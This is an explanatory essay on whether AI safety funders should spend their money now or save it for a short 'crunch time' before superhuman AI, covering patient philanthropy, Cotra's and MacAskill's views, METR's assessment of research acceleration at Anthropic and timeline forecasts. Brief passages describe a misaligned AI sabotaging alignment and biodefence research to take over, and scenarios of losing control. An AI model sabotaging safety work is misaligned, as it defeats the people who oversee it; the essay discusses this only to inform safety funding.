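# When to spend money on AI safety: before superhuman AI arrives or as it arrives

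## The choice between spending now and spending later

People who work on AI safety try to lower the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, either because the systems escape human control or because someone uses them to do great harm. Much of the worry concerns superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Funders of safety work have to decide what to fund and when. Front-loading means spending most of a budget early, while deferral means investing most of it to spend shortly before superhuman AI arrives or later. Informed people disagree widely about which is better, and the amounts of money involved have recently become very large.

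### What safety money buys, and who pays

Money spent on AI safety mostly buys people's time. Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking in 2024 at the large American funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that more than 80% of the funder's grant money goes to salaries. Some of those salaries pay technical researchers, who try to make AI systems honest and steerable, to understand what happens inside them, and to get useful work out of systems that nobody yet trusts. Others pay policy staff, who work on laws such as the transparency rules in New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53. Training programmes bring new people into both lines of work. Money can also buy physical defences, such as stockpiles of vaccines and protective equipment against a pandemic engineered with AI's help.

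Foundations, companies and governments all pay for AI safety. According to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is setting up a charitable fund with 5% of its shares but will keep its safety research inside the company. OpenAI has promised US$1 billion for cyberdefence (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort...*). The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, runs a programme called AI Resilience. Governments pay for public testing bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

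A grant from an independent funder adds little to a project that a company would have paid for anyway. It is likely to add more to political work, because Anthropic has ruled out lobbying and political giving with its new fund's shares, and a group that wants to criticise AI companies can hardly rely on their money.

### Four economic ideas

Suppose a foundation has $1 billion in December 2026, is free to spend all of it, and aims only to lower the risk from superhuman AI. The risk figures below are made up to illustrate the arithmetic.

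**Marginal value** is the risk reduction that the next dollar buys. Suppose the foundation's staff estimate that, in one research field within a single year, the first $10 million would cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.10 percentage points, the second by 0.06, the third by 0.03 and the fourth by 0.02. The first $30 million would buy a reduction of 0.19 points, an average of about 0.06 per $10 million, but the next $10 million would buy only 0.02. A funder that has spent $30 million should use the 0.02 to decide whether to spend more, because the average describes money already spent.

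**Diminishing returns** mean that each additional dollar spent in a year achieves less than the one before. This happens because the best projects get money first, good staff are scarce, and an organisation can absorb only so many recruits in a year. A large funder therefore has a reason to spread its spending over several years, even when no year is better than any other. Spending $40 million on the field in one year buys 0.21 points, while spending $20 million in each of two similar years buys 0.32, about 50% more for the same money.

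**Discounting** means counting a future benefit for less than the same benefit today. Even a patient foundation has reason to discount, because money spent too late may be useless. The point of no return is the date after which people who want to reduce the risk can no longer do much about it, and it may come before superhuman AI does. If investments grow by 8% a year and each year carries a 10% chance of passing the point of no return, a dollar held for one year is worth $1.08 × 0.9, or about 97 cents. After four years it is worth 89 cents. With growth of 20% a year, the same dollar would be worth $1.36 after four years, so the value of waiting depends on both the growth rate and the yearly risk.

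A **spending schedule** gives the share of the budget to spend each year. Here are two for the foundation, assuming that it spends at the start of each year and that its unspent money grows by 10% a year from the start of 2027.

| Year | Front-loading: share | Front-loading: spent | Deferral: share | Deferral: spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 40% | $400m | 5% | $50m |
| 2028 | 30% | $330m | 5% | $55m |
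| 2029 | 20% | $242m | 10% | $121m |
| 2030 | 10% | $133m | 80% | $1,065m |
| Total | 100% | $1,105m | 100% | $1,291m |

The foundation that defers spends $186 million more in total. But if the point of no return comes at the end of 2029, it will have spent $226 million by then, compared with $972 million for the foundation that spends most of its money early.

### Crunch time, and two claims about it

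An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability that happens because AI does the research that improves AI, so each better system speeds up the development of the next. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write in *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* that it could bring a century's technological progress in far less time. Crunch time is the period when AI has automated most AI research but is not yet too powerful for humans to control. Cotra thinks it might last about a year by default. During that year, a funder could buy AI labour (research and other work done by AI systems, paid for as computing time or model access) and use it on the safety problems that the next generation of systems will pose.

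Even if safety work done just before superhuman AI is worth the most, it doesn't follow that funders should save their money for crunch time. A dollar spent earlier could still buy more risk reduction than a dollar held back. Either of these claims, about work and about money, can be true without the other.

Suppose a year of one skilled person's research reduces risk by 1 unit in 2027 and 5 units in crunch time, so that the claim about work holds. Spending $1 million in 2027 might train four people who will be doing safety research in crunch time, paid by other employers. A year of their work would yield 20 units. Investing the $1 million might double it, but if trained people are scarce in crunch time and cost $1 million a year each, the $2 million buys two researcher-years, or 10 units. Spending early reduces risk more in this example, even though all of the reduction comes from work done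 in crunch time.

If we change one assumption, so that AI systems can do the research and $2 million buys the equivalent of 40 researcher-years, deferral yields 200 units. The claim about money is then false, but the claim about work still holds.

Conversely, late spending can achieve more even if each researcher-year is worth less by then, because the money buys many more of them. If governments and companies have already made the main decisions by crunch time, a researcher-year then might be worth only half a unit. Paying four researchers $250,000 each in 2027 yields 4 units, while saving the money to buy 40 researcher-years of AI labour later yields 20.

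The stockpile is a real case in which both claims could hold. Protective equipment would be useful in crunch time or after, but Cotra lists it as having a long lead time, the time a project needs before it yields anything, however much money it has. A foundation that waits for crunch time to order masks may get them too late. Even William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought and the best-known advocate of deferral, accepts a case for this kind of early spending. In a passage that appears in Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, he divides giving into ordinary donations, investment for later donations, and spending now that makes later giving faster and more effective, and says that this last kind will often look best. Manifund, a grantmaking platform, replies that ordinary donations do much the same job, since they give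 funders practice and start organisations that can grow. If Manifund is right, much of what looks like front-loading also prepares for crunch time.

### From patient philanthropy to AI

The question of whether to spend now or later is much older than the worry about AI. In 1784 a French mathematician joked that Benjamin Franklin would favour investing money for centuries and then spending it on utopian projects. Franklin liked the idea and left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be spent 200 years after his death. By 1990 Boston's bequest had grown to $5 million and Philadelphia's to $2.3 million.

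MacAskill's *When should an effective altruist donate?* (2019) notes that accepted views on when to spend vary oddly. Most people think a government should borrow to spend sooner on social programmes, while foundations commonly invest their money and pay it out slowly. MacAskill suspected that some bias explained part of the difference. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with limited resources, had already debated the question on blogs in the mid-2010s, mostly in relation to global poverty and time horizons of about a decade.

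In Wiblin, Lempel and Harris's interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'...* (2020), Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford, makes the case for investing over centuries before spending. At 5% a year, $1,000 grows to more than $125,000 in one century and $17 million in two. Later donors will also know more than we do, just as we know that bed nets prevent malaria, which nobody could have known in 1820. Trammell argues that the present is unlikely to be the time when money can do the most good, just as a needy person you happen to pass in the street is unlikely to be the one who could make best use of your money. There are serious objections to waiting. A war or a financial collapse may destroy the fund, and its trustees may undergo value drift, a change in a donor's aims or resolve between saving money and spending it.

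In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021), Trammell also studied funders who pay for the same thing but differ in patience. In the simplest settings, the patient funders spend nothing early and the impatient ones spend nothing later. A funder's best schedule therefore depends on everyone else's, which will matter a good deal for AI.

Founders Pledge's *Investing to give report* (2020) calculates the value of waiting to give, relative to giving now. Sjir Hoeijmakers led the research at the charity, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving. In the report's example, a donor named Mary can give $1 million now or invest it for ten years. The value of waiting is the product of three numbers: how much the money grows, the chance that it still goes to high-impact causes, and how cost-effective the best opportunities are by then compared with now. If her money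 doubles, the chance is 90%, and the best opportunities are half as cost-effective, the value is 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9, so waiting is slightly worse than giving now.

Founders Pledge estimated a 70% chance that waiting beats spending now, and gave waiting an average score of nine, with a 90% range from 0.1 to almost 40. That average deserves little weight by itself because it comes mainly from the chance that research will reveal far better things to fund, and the evidence for that chance is a survey of experts who did not all agree.

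Few donors acted on the idea. The Patient Philanthropy Fund opened in 2021 with $1 million, according to *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* (Hoeijmakers, 2021). It held about $3.2 million in late 2026, according to Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* page. Its 2025 grant, to the AI evaluator METR, was $5,393.

Most of the logic of this debate also applies to AI, but the circumstances differ. Trammell's donor waits for a pivotal moment that may be centuries away, while someone who expects superhuman AI within a few years thinks that moment is nearly here. That person must also consider a point of no return, after which Mary's third number could fall to almost nothing. The early formal work on AI therefore argued against waiting long. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital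 a year on AI risk, when they were spending at most 3%.

In mid-2026 MacAskill and a colleague, Tom Davidson, revived the argument for waiting in a new form. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* they argued that most philanthropic money should be spent during the intelligence explosion, though they think the case is much weaker for small donors. In 2020 Founders Pledge had addressed its advice to individuals and warned that it held less well for budgets above $100 million, so the advice to wait has shifted towards larger donors. Diminishing returns may be one reason, because a small donor can put everything into this year's best grant, while a billionaire soon has to fund weaker ones.

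Many more people are suddenly in the billionaire's position. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left its foundation with a 26% stake in the company. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its seven co-founders had already promised to give away 80% of their equity. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) valued that pledge at $112 billion. MacAskill estimates that the good opportunities open to a large donor today total perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Not all of the new money is for AI safety, but even a modest part of it could far exceed that figure, and it is arriving when many forecasters expect crunch time to be close.

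### What the foundation has to find out

For the foundation with $1 billion the disagreement is easy to put in dollars. MacAskill's draft estimate was that a large donor might give 5% of its budget before the end of 2029, which is $50 million. Manifund's answer was 30–50%, or $300 million to $500 million. To choose between them, or to reject both, the foundation has to work through these questions:

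1. Is crunch time really when safety work is worth the most, or will the decisive choices have come earlier?
2. When will crunch time come, and how should the foundation spread its budget over dates that nobody can predict well?
3. Which projects have lead times so long that they must start now, and which can wait?
4. Will invested money grow faster than the giving of other donors, many of whom hold shares in the same AI companies?
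5. How much AI labour could the foundation buy in crunch time, and would anyone sell it?
6. What spending schedule follows when all these answers go into one calculation, and how far does it shift when one of them is wrong?
7. How much should the foundation spend in 2027, and what must it set up now so that it can still spend the rest quickly, and for the same purpose, when the time comes?

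## Whether the last period before superhuman AI matters most

People who want to save money for crunch time usually believe that safety work done then will be worth more than the same work done earlier. They have four main reasons:

1. People will make decisions in crunch time that nobody can easily reverse.
2. Researchers will be able to study AI systems that closely resemble the dangerous ones.
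3. AI systems will be able to do much of the work.
4. Governments, companies and the public will be paying attention, so they will be readier to act on what researchers find.

Any of these could be wrong without affecting the others. But each favors later work only if it is more true of crunch time than of the years before it. For example, if decisions made in 2027 are as hard to reverse as those made in crunch time, irreversibility is no reason to prefer later work.

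### The case for a window of about a year

In an interview recorded with 80,000 Hours in October 2025, Ajeya Cotra gave detailed reasons to expect AI help to be most valuable just before superhuman AI arrives. During this "crunch time", she said, progress that people had expected over the next ten to thirty years might happen in a year or two, or even six months. AI could then supply much more skilled labour than safety work has ever had.

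Cotra wants people to move as much of that labour as possible from improving AI to protecting against it. AI systems could find and fix flaws in the software that runs power grids, speed up defences against new pathogens, and help rival groups reach compromises. They could also help to align the next generation of AI systems, which would then help to align the one after it.

AI can already help with some research, and Cotra agrees that people should use it for safety work as soon as it is good enough. She still singles out crunch time, partly because time will be so short, and partly because AI that excels at AI research can be used to improve AI's weaker skills. People could then produce a system that is good at biodefence, for example, much more easily than they can today.

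Among other conditions, her plan needs the window to last at least six months, and preferably twelve, even if nobody manages to slow AI down. If a system went from useful to vastly superhuman within days or weeks, people probably wouldn't notice until it was too late. The window could also be much longer than a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that once AI can stand in for human researchers, it could bring a century of technological progress in a decade, even if it never speeds up its own development. A ten-year window would leave time for ordinary hiring and grantmaking, so a foundation would have little reason to save its money for one particular moment.

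People also have to notice that the window has opened. Companies publish test scores when they release a model, but those scores may reveal nothing about a stronger model they use only internally. Cotra would like them to publish their best internal scores every three months. She would learn more from the share of code changes that AI both writes and reviews, since that shows how much authority a company has handed over to AI. The clearest sign would be a company making discoveries faster than before, but it would come very late.

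Finally, the AI systems have to be good at more than AI research. Cotra describes an unlucky case in which they are very good at making AI learn more efficiently but poor at everything else. People would then know that they were in crunch time but have no useful help from AI. She is somewhat reassured that much technical safety research looks like ordinary machine-learning research, and says that her friends who get big speed-ups from AI are safety researchers. She expects AI to help less with policy design, negotiation and moral philosophy. A funder that mainly supports policy work should therefore put less weight on cheap AI labour than a funder of technical research.

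Even capable systems might not be willing to help. A misaligned AI that wanted to take over would have reason to do alignment research badly and to sabotage work on biodefence. Cotra is fairly optimistic that researchers can get useful work out of early systems without trusting them. She thinks the plan is more likely to fail because companies under pressure from competitors never move much AI labour to safety. A company with AI labour equivalent to 100,000 very able people might put only 100 of them on safety. Outsiders could then double the effort by paying for another 100, if the company would sell them the labour.

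### Working with systems close to the dangerous ones

In February 2023 the AI safety company Conjecture published *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, which criticised safety researchers for defending work that speeds up AI. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, replied in a comment on the forum LessWrong. He thought most of the safety community's work was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to catastrophe. He argued that as the danger becomes more immediate, people invest more in safety and adapt faster, and research becomes much more useful.

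Funders should be careful with this figure, which is one expert's judgement. Christiano added that the gap was smaller on average, presumably because a few early projects are worth far more than the rest. A foundation that can pick out those projects loses less by spending early. He was also comparing work done in 2023 with work done in the last period before superhuman AI. The gap should be smaller for work done in 2027, which will use much stronger models.

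Christiano's arithmetic suggests a smaller gap in value between later and earlier time as a whole. He supposed that speeding up AI now loses a year of preparation today and adds half a year later, when progress is slower than it would have been. The loss and gain are equal if later years are twice as valuable as present ones. But he concluded that faster progress had probably been harmful since around GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. If his example figures are right, he must have considered a later year less than twice as valuable as an earlier one. He also thought it fairly likely that he would change his mind and decide that really good safety work began only when researchers had systems in which they could study the risks.

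In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman similarly wrote that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. This is weak evidence, because a company that builds such models has an interest in saying so. A reader on LessWrong asked which work Altman meant.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), builds the same idea into a mathematical model. Bostrom asks when people now alive should want developers to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He supposes that a successful launch would bring medicine good enough to raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. On those figures, launching immediately lengthens the average life unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97%. Waiting is worthwhile only if safety improves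 fast enough to make up for the deaths in the meantime, about 170,000 a day.

Bostrom divides the time before artificial general intelligence (AGI) is widely deployed into two phases. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its precursors, and they make moderate progress on safety. Once developers have an AGI system, researchers can experiment on it and use it as an assistant. Bostrom assumes that safety progress is then very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, back to its earlier pace for several years, and very slow after that. Under these assumptions, the best plan for a wide range of starting risks is to pause for some months or a few years once AGI is available. If people could also control the pace of development before then, they would often do best to speed it up to reach the more productive second phase sooner.

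This result comes from the assumed burst of safety progress, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the risk from launching AGI is 15% when it first becomes available, and a person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying in any year before the launch. With an immediate launch, the person has an 85% chance of living to enjoy the benefits. If a year's pause cuts the risk by 60%, to 6%, that chance rises to 0.975 × 0.94, or about 92%. But if the pause cuts the risk by only 10%, to 13.5%, the chance falls to about 84%, which is worse than launching immediately.

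Bostrom gives sensible reasons for expecting a burst of safety progress, but his model assumes the burst, so it can't be evidence for it. His preference for speed comes from counting only people alive today. A foundation that cares about future generations, or that just wants to lower the risk from AI, has much less reason to hurry. It could still accept that the months after AGI becomes available will be unusually productive for safety research.

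Those months are useful only if people act on what they learn. In another version of the model, Bostrom adds tests that a riskier system is more likely to fail. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it fails. Research at this point is valuable partly because it can stop a dangerous launch. Much of that value disappears if competition forces companies to launch regardless of the test results.

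### What attention does to the value of a dollar

Cotra expects clear evidence of an intelligence explosion to set off a debate across society, as COVID did. Technical experts who now regard the danger as science fiction might then change their minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse are less sure that there will be such a moment, because people may never agree that something serious is happening if each advance in AI is modest. They suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger point that marks the start of the intelligence explosion.

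Even if attention rises, it may reduce the value of the next dollar, because other people will start paying for the best projects. Outside money already adds little to work that companies would pay for anyway. The essay *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* gives the example of training models not to take harmful actions, which companies need for commercial reasons. This is less of a problem for work aimed specifically at preventing an existential catastrophe.

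In the earlier example of a research field, the first $10 million spent in a year cuts the chance of catastrophe by 0.10 percentage points and the fourth $10 million cuts it by 0.02. Suppose that public alarm in crunch time doubles what every project achieves, but also brings in $30 million from other funders, who take the best projects. The foundation's $10 million would then be the fourth, and would cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.04 points. That is less than half the 0.10 points it would have achieved in a quiet year with no other funders, even though each project achieves twice as much in crunch time.

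### Decisions that people cannot leave to later AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that several kinds of problem need work before superhuman AI arrives. Others think that alignment is the only problem worth working on now. They argue that a misaligned superhuman AI will take over, so no other problem will matter, and that people can use an aligned one to solve everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. Searching by hand for new drugs, for instance, only helps until AI can do it far faster.

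A problem may come before the AI that could solve it. A small group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. If the group also controlled the superhuman AI that came next, nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI acting alone, because taking over is easier with the help of people who already have power.

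Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. The United States and China could each promise now that, if it develops superhuman AI first, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one country has won, it has no reason to make the promise. Similarly, almost everyone within a country might support rules against one person or a tiny group taking over the government, until it becomes clear who stands to gain.

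Early work can also determine who gets help from AI, and how soon. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025, civil servants working on sensitive matters in the United States and Britain could not easily use the best models. Changing those rules and training staff in advance might give governments good AI advice a few months sooner, which could matter a lot if years' worth of progress happens in months.

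### The view that the decisive choices come earlier

If many of these opportunities close before crunch time, the decisive choices may come earlier too. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how far countries build up drone armies later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. A new agreement might still be in force when AI makes asteroid mining practical, and the first country to claim those resources could come to dominate other countries.

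Much also depends on who is in charge. Political terms usually last years, and replacing a chief executive can take months or longer. If crunch time lasts a year, most of the people who run governments and AI companies at the start will still run them at the end. A funder who wants to get more responsible people into those positions, or to change companies' plans, has to act beforehand. Cotra doubts that a large corporation can suddenly redirect its resources, and would like companies to steadily raise the share of computing power they devote to safety as their systems improve.

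Developers are making other lasting choices in how they train AI. They write model specifications, which describe how an AI system should behave, and might have to decide what the system does if a president gives an order that seems to conflict with the constitution. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that norms set in today's specifications could carry over to superhuman advisers. In reply to Christiano, writers at Conjecture argued that the chance to make an even bigger choice had already passed. They thought the field could have taken a different direction until GPT-2 and GPT-3 drew attention to scaling up large, general-purpose language models. Splitting problems up among smaller models, for example, might have been safer.

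Some early choices can be changed later. A developer can rewrite its specification for the next model, and a legislature can amend a law. But a year is very little time to pass a law, negotiate a treaty or change who runs a company, even with good AI advice. Technical researchers can run many experiments in a year, and many more if AI does most of the work. The case that the last period matters most is therefore stronger for technical research than for law, diplomacy and company governance.

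### Whether any one time is likely to be the most influential

The philosopher Derek Parfit made a much broader claim about timing. He wrote that we live during the hinge of history, and that humanity will survive its most dangerous and decisive period if we act wisely in the next few centuries. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argues that we are probably not among the most influential people who will ever live. He measures a time's influence by how much good a person could expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time rather than investing it. This depends on the person's knowledge as well as their opportunities. If a hunter-gatherer once had the chance to shape the whole human future but could not have known it, that time was pivotal but not influential.

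MacAskill first appeals to base rates. Before we look at any evidence, he argues, we should think of ourselves as a random draw from all people. If humanity spreads to other stars and a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that we are among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion to come, it is one in a hundred million. To raise even that chance to one in ten, we would need evidence that favours the claim by a factor of about ten million. When a good randomised trial just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance, its result favours the claim being tested by a factor of about three. Since the arguments about AI are informal, MacAskill thinks it more likely that we have made a mistake than that our time is so special.

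Like Trammell, MacAskill argues that later donors will use money better because they will know more, and he points to a long trend of growing knowledge. An educated European in 1600 believed in witches and werewolves, thought slavery was natural, and could not have made a reasonable guess about how to improve the distant future. Even in 1970, people could do little about the risk from misaligned AI.

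MacAskill concedes that our time is unusual in some ways, above all in its rapid economic growth. That growth can't last, because even at 2% a year, the economy in 10,000 years would produce 10<sup>19</sup> times today's total output for every atom in the galaxy. If the future depends on how people handle a few crucial technologies, they are more likely to face one while technology is advancing quickly. But he thinks this makes the next few centuries special and gives little reason to single out the present.

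In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) rejects both arguments. He notes that MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that humanity will survive and spread through the galaxy. If we knew we would survive, preventing extinction would not be urgent, but Parfit thought our time was decisive because we might not.

The base rate is much higher if humanity might end early. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation, of 7.7 billion people, is the last. If it is, anyone alive today has a 1 in 7,700 chance of being among the million most influential people from now on. The overall chance is therefore at least 1 in 77,000, which is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion.

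Mogensen replies to the argument from growing knowledge by questioning how MacAskill distinguishes spending from investing. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investing, but seems to count other efforts to change people's values as spending, and it is hard to see why the two should be treated differently. Mogensen also points out that a donor has to compare spending now with investing now. If both have become more valuable over the centuries at the same rate, the trend gives no reason to save.

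Most of this debate covers too long a period to help a foundation choosing between 2027 and a crunch time that may come within a few years. A base rate calculated over trillions of people gives no reason to prefer one of those dates to the other. The argument from growing knowledge is more useful, because researchers may learn a lot about AI in a few years.

### What follows for money

Even if work is worth most in crunch time, a foundation can pay for some of it years in advance, for example by training researchers. The essay *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) describes two ways early research could affect what people achieve in crunch time. In the additive model, AI's output adds to what people have already done, so research done today makes little difference to the total. In the multiplicative model, human expertise multiplies AI's output, because people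 have to direct the AI and judge its results. Each unit of expertise built today is then worth ten times as much in crunch time.

Suppose that the multiplicative model is right, that people can only build expertise early, and that the foundation is the only funder. The foundation's results in crunch time then equal the money it has spent on expertise multiplied by the money it has left for AI labour. Its best plan is to spend $500 million on each, which gives 500 × 500 = 250,000 units. Spending 5% early, as in MacAskill's draft estimate, gives 50 × 950 = 47,500 units, or about a fifth as much. Investment growth would not change the best split, because it would multiply every plan's results by the same factor.

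If other funders have already paid for $1 billion worth of expertise, the foundation should save its whole budget for AI labour. That produces 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 units, while spending half the budget on more expertise produces only 1,500 × 500 = 750,000. All the results come in crunch time in both cases, but the foundation should spend half its budget early in the previous case and nothing early in this one.

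## Estimating when the period comes and spreading the budget over it

To plan its spending, a foundation has to estimate when crunch time will start, how long it will last, and when the point of no return will come. The length matters because money takes time to spend well. A funder that needs six months to choose and pay grantees would get little done in a crunch time of eight months. All of the spending has to take effect before the point of no return.

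### Why the deadline may come before superhuman AI

In *The date of AI Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argued that people who plan around AI should care most about the point of no return, which may come years before anyone deploys superhuman AI. He described three ways this could happen, only the first of which involves a superhuman system. A developer might be about to deploy an unaligned superhuman system that others could soon copy, so stopping that developer would achieve little. Companies might build narrower AI systems into the economy faster than safety research could keep up, while economic and political pressure prevented a change of course. Or persuasion tools might split the public into entrenched camps that could no longer discuss the risk seriously.

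A foundation can't rely on economic statistics for advance warning. Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that the point of no return is reasonably likely to come before the world economy starts growing noticeably faster than usual. He didn't think his arguments were conclusive. He also expected people to lose influence over an extended period, so any single deadline is a simplification.

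Forecasters mostly estimate dates that are easier to define than the start and end of crunch time. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. It also forecasts when superhuman AI itself will arrive. Crunch time should start a little before the first date and will end by about the second, or earlier if people lose control before then.

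### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence on how close crunch time is comes from Anthropic. A small team from the AI evaluator METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research there (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It reviewed internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The main finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

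METR measured how fast Anthropic's models are improving, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this drop may occur because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work could be slower.

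METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind either judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. Even people who saw it could interpret much of it in several ways.

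The result surprised some close observers. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026). Mowshowitz thinks people should have expected the result, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same thing.

Ajeya Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the study. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up human researchers by much more than that. Her reasoning goes like this:

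1. A model's abilities depend on the computing power used to train it as well as on better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast.
2. Researchers need computing power for experiments too. If this matters about as much as their own labour, their labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
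3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. After several months of this, the necessary speed-up may be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure. If researchers are ten times faster, AI must already be doing most of what used to fill their time, and crunch time may be starting at Anthropic now. But the figure depends on rough assumptions and on staff's estimates of their own productivity. Cotra's third step is another reason for caution, because as discoveries get harder, AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at its present pace.

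Anthropic has reached a similar conclusion about its own progress. Under its safety policy, the company meets a threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI could plausibly be the reason. On November 10 it said in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was unsure. The filing is therefore partly a forecast, from a company that can see its own unreleased work. METR thinks the change may have come sooner. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's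 Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed its early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

### Forecasts for 2027 and later

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI development substantially. They also give a 35–65% chance that superhuman AI will arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

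The group estimated from METR's figures that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. It then used several methods to work out what would follow:

| Method | Expected arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
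| Extend the trend in how much speed-up each gain in AI ability brings | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

The last date moves later if the model also has to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. The methods agree fairly well, but their agreement is less reassuring because they use much of the same information from one company. If METR overestimated the acceleration, or Anthropic is unusual, several of these dates are probably too early.

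These forecasts also suggest that crunch time could be short. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in the middle of 2027 and superhuman AI has an even chance of arriving by the end of that year, the gap between them could easily be six months or less. Cotra thinks her plan for using AI labour needs at least about six months. Earlier in the year, the group had expected crunch time to be longer. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario. At that pace, it would take about a year and a half to go from fully automated coding in late 2027 to superintelligence in mid-2029.

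Mowshowitz expects somewhat slower progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even if nobody tried to slow down. He notes that past data are noisy and that, when progress compounds, a small difference in acceleration can move the date a lot. He thinks humanity could realistically pass the point of no return in 2027, but considers it unlikely. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

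Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives reasons for later dates in *My AI Opinions*. He expects a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028. If better algorithms depend heavily on computing power, the shortage could slow progress more than he expects. Cotra's calculation gives this possibility some support, since she assumes that experiments matter about as much as researchers' labour. Alexander also leaves some probability for dates after 2045, partly because some smart people think they are possible and partly because he may be wrong about everything.

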